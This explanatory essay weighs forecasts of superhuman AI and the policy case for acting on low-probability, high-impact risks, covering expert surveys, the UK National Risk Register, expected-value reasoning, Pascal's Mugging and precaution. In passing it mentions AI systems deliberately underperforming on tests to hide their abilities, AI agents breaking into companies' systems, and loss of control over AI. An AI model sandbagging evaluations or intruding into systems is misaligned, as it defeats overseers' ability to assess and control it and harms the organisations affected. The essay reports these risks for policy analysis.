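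An older survey makes the trend look less dramatic. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports forecasts that Vincent Müller and Bostrom collected from several groups in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The 50% date is almost the same as the one AI Impacts got more than a decade later, though the two surveys used different definitions and asked different people.

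The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more exact test, because some of its questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions about threats to humanity. They worked through four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as nearly 3%, which was the experts' median. Superforecasters put it well below 1%. Nobody can check those estimates yet, but the forecasters also made predictions about AI's abilities. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI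 systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

One surprise doesn't prove that someone is a bad forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But more recent forecasts have also looked too slow. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so AI had nearly reached the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

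This is some reason to expect AI to do better on tests than the panel predicts. It is weaker evidence that superhuman AI will arrive sooner than the panel expects, because success on tests doesn't always carry over to real work. Nobody has a record of predicting human-level or superhuman AI correctly, since no date for either has been confirmed. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on the ten-level scale, about twice as much as the experts' did. The superforecasters ended up close to the experts, so they have already lost some of their earlier scepticism.

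### Does "low-probability" still describe the event?

The probability depends on the route and the date. In the table below, "low" means under about one in ten, and only superhuman intelligence that gains lasting influence counts.

| Route | Before 2040 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, including groups of AI agents | Around the boundary | Probably not low |
| Brain emulation | Very low | Low, unless AI stalls or greatly speeds up the research |
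| Genetics | Close to zero | Low, because the necessary methods are unproven |
| Brain-computer interfaces and drugs | Very low | Low, because nobody has shown how they could work |

The best guide to AI's effect before 2040 is the panel's estimate of an 8.5–11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasters have underestimated progress on some tests, which is a reason to put the chance a little higher. "Low-probability" still seems right for the next two or three years, because a superhuman system would have to appear and then gain lasting influence in that time, though some company researchers would disagree.

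The biological entries are low mainly because these routes take a long time and depend on science that doesn't exist yet. A genetically enhanced child conceived today would still be at school in 2040. By 2100 there would be time for several attempts, but AI would probably have reached superhuman intelligence first unless it had met some serious obstacle. If AI failed, the chance that one of the biological routes succeeded would matter much more than it does now.

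A low estimate for the whole century remains defensible, and the early history of AI forecasts gives it some support. A sceptic who trusts the survey question about jobs more than the one about tasks might give human-level AI about a 50% chance by 2100. If they then put rapid self-improvement at 20% and a transformation of the world at 30%, the low ends of Nielsen's moderate ranges, multiplying the three gives 3%.

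An estimate below 1% is harder to defend. Someone who accepts the panel's 80% for human-level AI would have to give the two remaining steps a combined probability of less than 1.25%, or about 11% each. For the last step, that is below the sceptical end of Nielsen's widest range. They would need a specific reason to think that machines could equal the best professionals in every office job, yet almost certainly never go much further or change the world much.

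## How should a small chance of a very large effect be weighed?

A sceptic who sees a 3% chance that superhuman intelligence will transform the world this century still has to decide whether to act on it. Governments face the same kind of decision when they prepare for disasters that are unlikely in any given year.

### Where the category comes from

In autumn 2010 the British government's chief scientific adviser asked a panel of experts how ministers could avoid surprises from rare events. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned the work, which became the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012). The panel was concerned with events that happen rarely or have never happened, and that could do damage beyond everyday experience. Its examples included a storm surge overtopping the Thames Barrier, which experts understood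 fairly well, and severe space weather, which they knew about but understood poorly. The panel also blamed a lack of imagination for failures to anticipate such events. Before the great Japanese earthquake of 2011, experts had not thought that part of the fault could produce such a large one.

Planners compare such events in the UK's National Risk Register, which rates each risk by its impact and its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for malicious acts, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the highest impact rating and a likelihood of 5–25%. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) reports that the government gives a severe solar storm the same likelihood. The largest storm on record disrupted telegraphs in 1859, and a similar one today could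 disrupt flights for weeks and cut off power in some areas.

These events are less improbable than the label suggests, since a 5% chance every five years becomes a 64% chance over a century. Converted to a five-year rate, an 8.5–11% chance that by 2040 AI becomes as important as the rise of humans is about 3–4%, which would put it in the register's middle band. The sceptic's 3% for the rest of the century is about 0.2% per five years, on the border of the lowest band. Both conversions assume the chance is spread evenly over time, although it is probably smaller now than it will be later.

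The register is a poor fit for superhuman intelligence in other ways. Planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. In 2012 they excluded extremely unlikely scenarios altogether and kept risks with too little evidence on a separate list. Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to Parliament, that the national assessment captures risks badly when their likelihood is hard to estimate. The government now treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, a minister replied that a different government register covers it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

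### An event with no past cases

Scientists can use records of small solar storms to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters of superhuman intelligence have no comparable records, so they have to rely on arguments, expert judgement and comparisons with events that may not be similar enough, such as the rise of humans.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this as a difference of degree. It notes that the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but their managers still had to decide whether to launch. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the decision, because doing nothing is also a choice.

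Superhuman intelligence also differs from a solar storm because people would create it, so its probability depends on what they decide to do. Its enormous potential benefits could give people a reason to hurry, which a solar storm doesn't. The term "black swan", which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning* (2012) uses for the panel's subject, doesn't quite fit superhuman intelligence. Black swans look predictable only afterwards, and people have been predicting superhuman machines for over sixty years.

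Planners who lack a probability can test policies against several possible futures. In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They range from slow progress with little disruption to a takeoff that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026). A minister can use such a test to find out that a policy would fail in one of the scenarios, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing that failure.

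### Expected value

The usual way to decide how much to spend is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of losing £100 has an expected loss of £1.

Solar storms are a real example. The National Audit Office cites an estimate that a severe storm would cost Britain about £9 billion. If the chance of such a storm in five years is 5–25%, the expected loss is between £450 million and £2.25 billion. The Met Office's space weather centre costs about £6.7 million a year, or £33.5 million over five years. Britain has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite that should improve forecasts for five years from 2031.

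| Chance of a severe storm in five years | Expected loss | Cut in losses that would pay for the forecasting centre | Cut in losses that would pay for Vigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £450 million | 7% | 67% |
| 25% | £2.25 billion | 1.5% | 13% |

The forecasting centre looks like good value if electricity companies act on its warnings, for example by switching off vulnerable transformers. The case for the Vigil satellite depends much more on the probability. The table leaves out the satellite's benefits to other countries and to science, and the £9 billion figure is very uncertain.

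### When the argument might be wrong

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't adopt this number, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

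Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance of both is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's estimate. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

An error rate of one in a thousand may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers if readers examined them all as closely as those in the top journals. They also discuss a particle collider safety argument that put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when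 two researchers noticed a real gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was still tiny, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real.

Physicists have sometimes been much more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. People are not reliable enough at checking arguments to support a figure that low.

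The same applies to a proof that superhuman intelligence is impossible. If the proof has a 5% chance of being wrong, and superhuman intelligence would have a 10% chance of transforming the world if the proof were wrong, the overall chance of that transformation is 0.5%. Correcting for possible error barely changes an estimate that is already around 10%, and it lowers predictions that are close to certain.

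One objection is that this reasoning could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Building a machine more intelligent than its makers is different, because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

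In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a cost-benefit calculation can break down even when it is done correctly. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns "fat tails", where the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

Suppose a loss of £1 billion has a 10% chance, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. Each size of disaster then adds £100 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as larger disasters are included. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the added amounts would shrink from £100 million to £10 million to £1 million and so on, and the total would level off at about £111 million.

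Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when people have few observations from which to learn how bad things could get. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Together, fat tails and this assumption imply that society should give up an unlimited amount to protect itself.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on this assumption of unlimited harm. The assumption would mean sacrificing nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, which no society does. If the worst catastrophe is only finitely bad, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman accepted this but pointed out that the answer can then depend heavily on where one sets the limit. If each tenfold larger loss in the example is only five times less likely, raising the limit from £1,000 trillion to a thousand times that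 amount makes the expected loss about eight times as large.

The theorem is even harder to apply to superhuman intelligence, because the benefits could have a fat tail too. If both the gains and the losses have no limit, the sum has no definite value, so it can't be used to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

### Why research comes first

Early research can be worthwhile even when large precautions are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system will cause £1,000 billion of damage unless the government takes precautions costing £150 billion. Doing nothing has an expected loss of £100 billion, so the precautions aren't worth buying. Now suppose £5 billion of research would reveal whether the danger is real. The government would need the precautions only one time in ten, at an expected cost of £15 billion. Including the research, the total expected cost would be £20 billion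 instead of £100 billion. Even if the research detected a real danger only half the time, the expected cost would be £62.5 billion.

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, also proved that collecting free evidence never lowers the expected value of the best decision. The Government Office for Science cites his later warning that evidence can still mislead an investigator who lacks other knowledge. For example, surveys in the 1960s suggested that smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes did not smoke more of them, so switching looked safer. Public health scientists had not foreseen that manufacturers would add ventilation holes, which smokers could cover to take in more nicotine.

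Tests of AI could mislead in a similar way if a system performed badly on purpose to hide its abilities, a possibility the House of Lords Library describes. Research is useful only if it finishes while there is still time to take precautions, and a government that waits for proof may find out too late that those precautions take ten years to build.

The Blackett panel recommended studying near misses, in which a serious risk almost becomes real. After AI agents broke into several companies' systems in 2026, British ministers said they would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained that the plans had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

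### Pascal's Mugging

Maximizing expected value can also lead to absurd choices. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more days.

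Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. This reply works if the probability he assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows, but it is hard to explain why it always should.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He suggests a cut-off of about one in two quadrillion, which is high enough to justify ignoring the mugger. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

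Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, as the large gap between these two suggests. The result also depends on how people divide up a risk. A 1% risk over a century is about one in 3.7 million a day, so someone who decided afresh each morning and ignored any chance below one in a million would ignore it for the whole century. Small risks that many people ignore can also add up to a large one. If a million factories each accept a one in two million daily chance of an explosion, there will be an explosion every two days on average. Applying the cut-off to the combined risk from all the factories would help, but then people have to agree on which risks belong together.

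### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that Monton wants to avoid. His paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines "fanaticism" as the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain, no matter how tiny the chance.

One of his arguments uses a series of small trades. If you could save a million people for certain, you would probably accept a 99% chance of saving ten million instead. You might then accept a further 1% reduction in that chance to save a hundred million, and so on. After about 3,500 trades, your chance of saving anyone is near Monton's cut-off, but the number you might save is unimaginably large. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving a million people for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the trades, although it looks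 almost the same as the one before, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism can be in the strange position of having their choice depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient India. In some cases they would refuse a gamble even though they know they would accept it after learning more about those events, whatever they learned.

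These problems are serious, but fanaticism has problems too. Whoever describes the largest prize can control a fanatic's decisions, and someone can always describe a larger one. A fanatic's decision might also depend on whether a probability is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, which nobody can reliably tell apart. Putting an upper limit on value keeps ever larger prizes from controlling decisions, but once the world is close to that limit, saving another billion people counts for almost nothing. Philosophers have not found a rule that avoids all problems of this sort.

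### Does the objection apply at 1%?

Policymakers don't need to settle that dispute before dealing with a 1% risk, which is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off and 20 trillion times Monton's. *Big Bang, Low Bar* likewise argues that Pascal's Mugging is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord told Parliament that extreme risks "are not low in their probability", and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next century at one in six. That is his personal estimate, but even a tenth of it would be too high for Pascal's Mugging to apply.

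However, the chance that a particular action prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superhuman AI kills everyone, and a research programme removes a thousandth of that risk. The programme then has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is below Buffon's cut-off. If 1,000 people contribute equally, each has a one in 100 million chance.

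Most people accept odds like these in other settings, such as voting or vaccinating against a rare disease. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone would save 80,000 lives on average. That would justify the programme without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future. The fanaticism objection applies again if advocates need to count those trillions to justify their proposal, for example because it has only a one in a trillion chance of helping.

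### Can action change the odds, and at what cost?

A large risk gives people little reason to act if they can't reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey in which experts gave 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, suggests that practical measures would help. Even with them, five kinds would still have more than a 10% chance, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. These are judgements, since nobody has tried the measures on the systems that would matter. Some measures could even make things worse. For example, if only the most careful company paused, a less careful one might take the lead.

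Delay can also do harm. Suppose superhuman AI would save five million lives a year by curing diseases. Delaying it by a year would then be justified only if the delay reduced the chance of the AI killing all eight billion people by more than one in 1,600. People who accept this calculation can still disagree about whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much.

The answer is very different if future generations count as much as the present one. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, a year's delay hardly matters, provided it makes humanity safer. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree strongly about a pause.

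### Measures for every route, or only for AI?

Limits on large data centres would affect AI and brain emulation but not embryo selection, and a law on embryo editing would not affect AI. The routes also leave different amounts of time to respond. A government that waited until the first genetically enhanced children were born would still have about twenty years before they started work, while an automated AI research programme might leave it months. Measures aimed at AI are therefore more urgent, even if genetics is just as likely to succeed eventually.

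Other measures would help whatever caused the emergency. The UK Government already prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. Better cyber defences, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and hospitals that can operate without their computers would be useful against a hostile superhuman AI, a human attacker or an ordinary software failure. They might not stop a vastly superior opponent, but they would be worth having even if superhuman intelligence never arrived.

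### Precaution or present harms?

The precautionary view is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, because extinction is permanent and a delay usually isn't. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) urged policymakers to consider unlikely events that could end humanity, despite the political difficulties. The campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has called for binding rules as well as research. It also warned that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor, since nobody has proved that one would work (Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*).

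Precaution can also count against a ban, because a ban could lead to a disaster, for example by delaying a vaccine during a pandemic or driving the research into secret military projects. Supporters of a ban therefore have to compare the risks of stopping with the risks of continuing.

Critics object that speculation about superhuman machines draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors argued this in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the exploitation of workers, the spread of fake media and the growing power of a few companies. Governments do have limited attention. When the National Audit Office asked departments why they had no plans for severe space weather, some blamed competing priorities and a lack of resources, even though space weather has a known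 mechanism and a historical record.

There is less evidence that worrying about one AI risk makes people ignore the others. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risks from AI did not reduce concern about its immediate harms. But they measured public opinion, and ministries dividing a fixed budget might behave differently.

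How much present and future interests conflict also depends on the measure. Incident reporting, independent testing and limits on the power of AI companies would address many present harms as well as future ones, and their burden is small compared with the possible losses. A worldwide halt would take far more political effort and could delay treatments for people who are ill now. It therefore requires stronger evidence that it would lower the risk than a research budget does.
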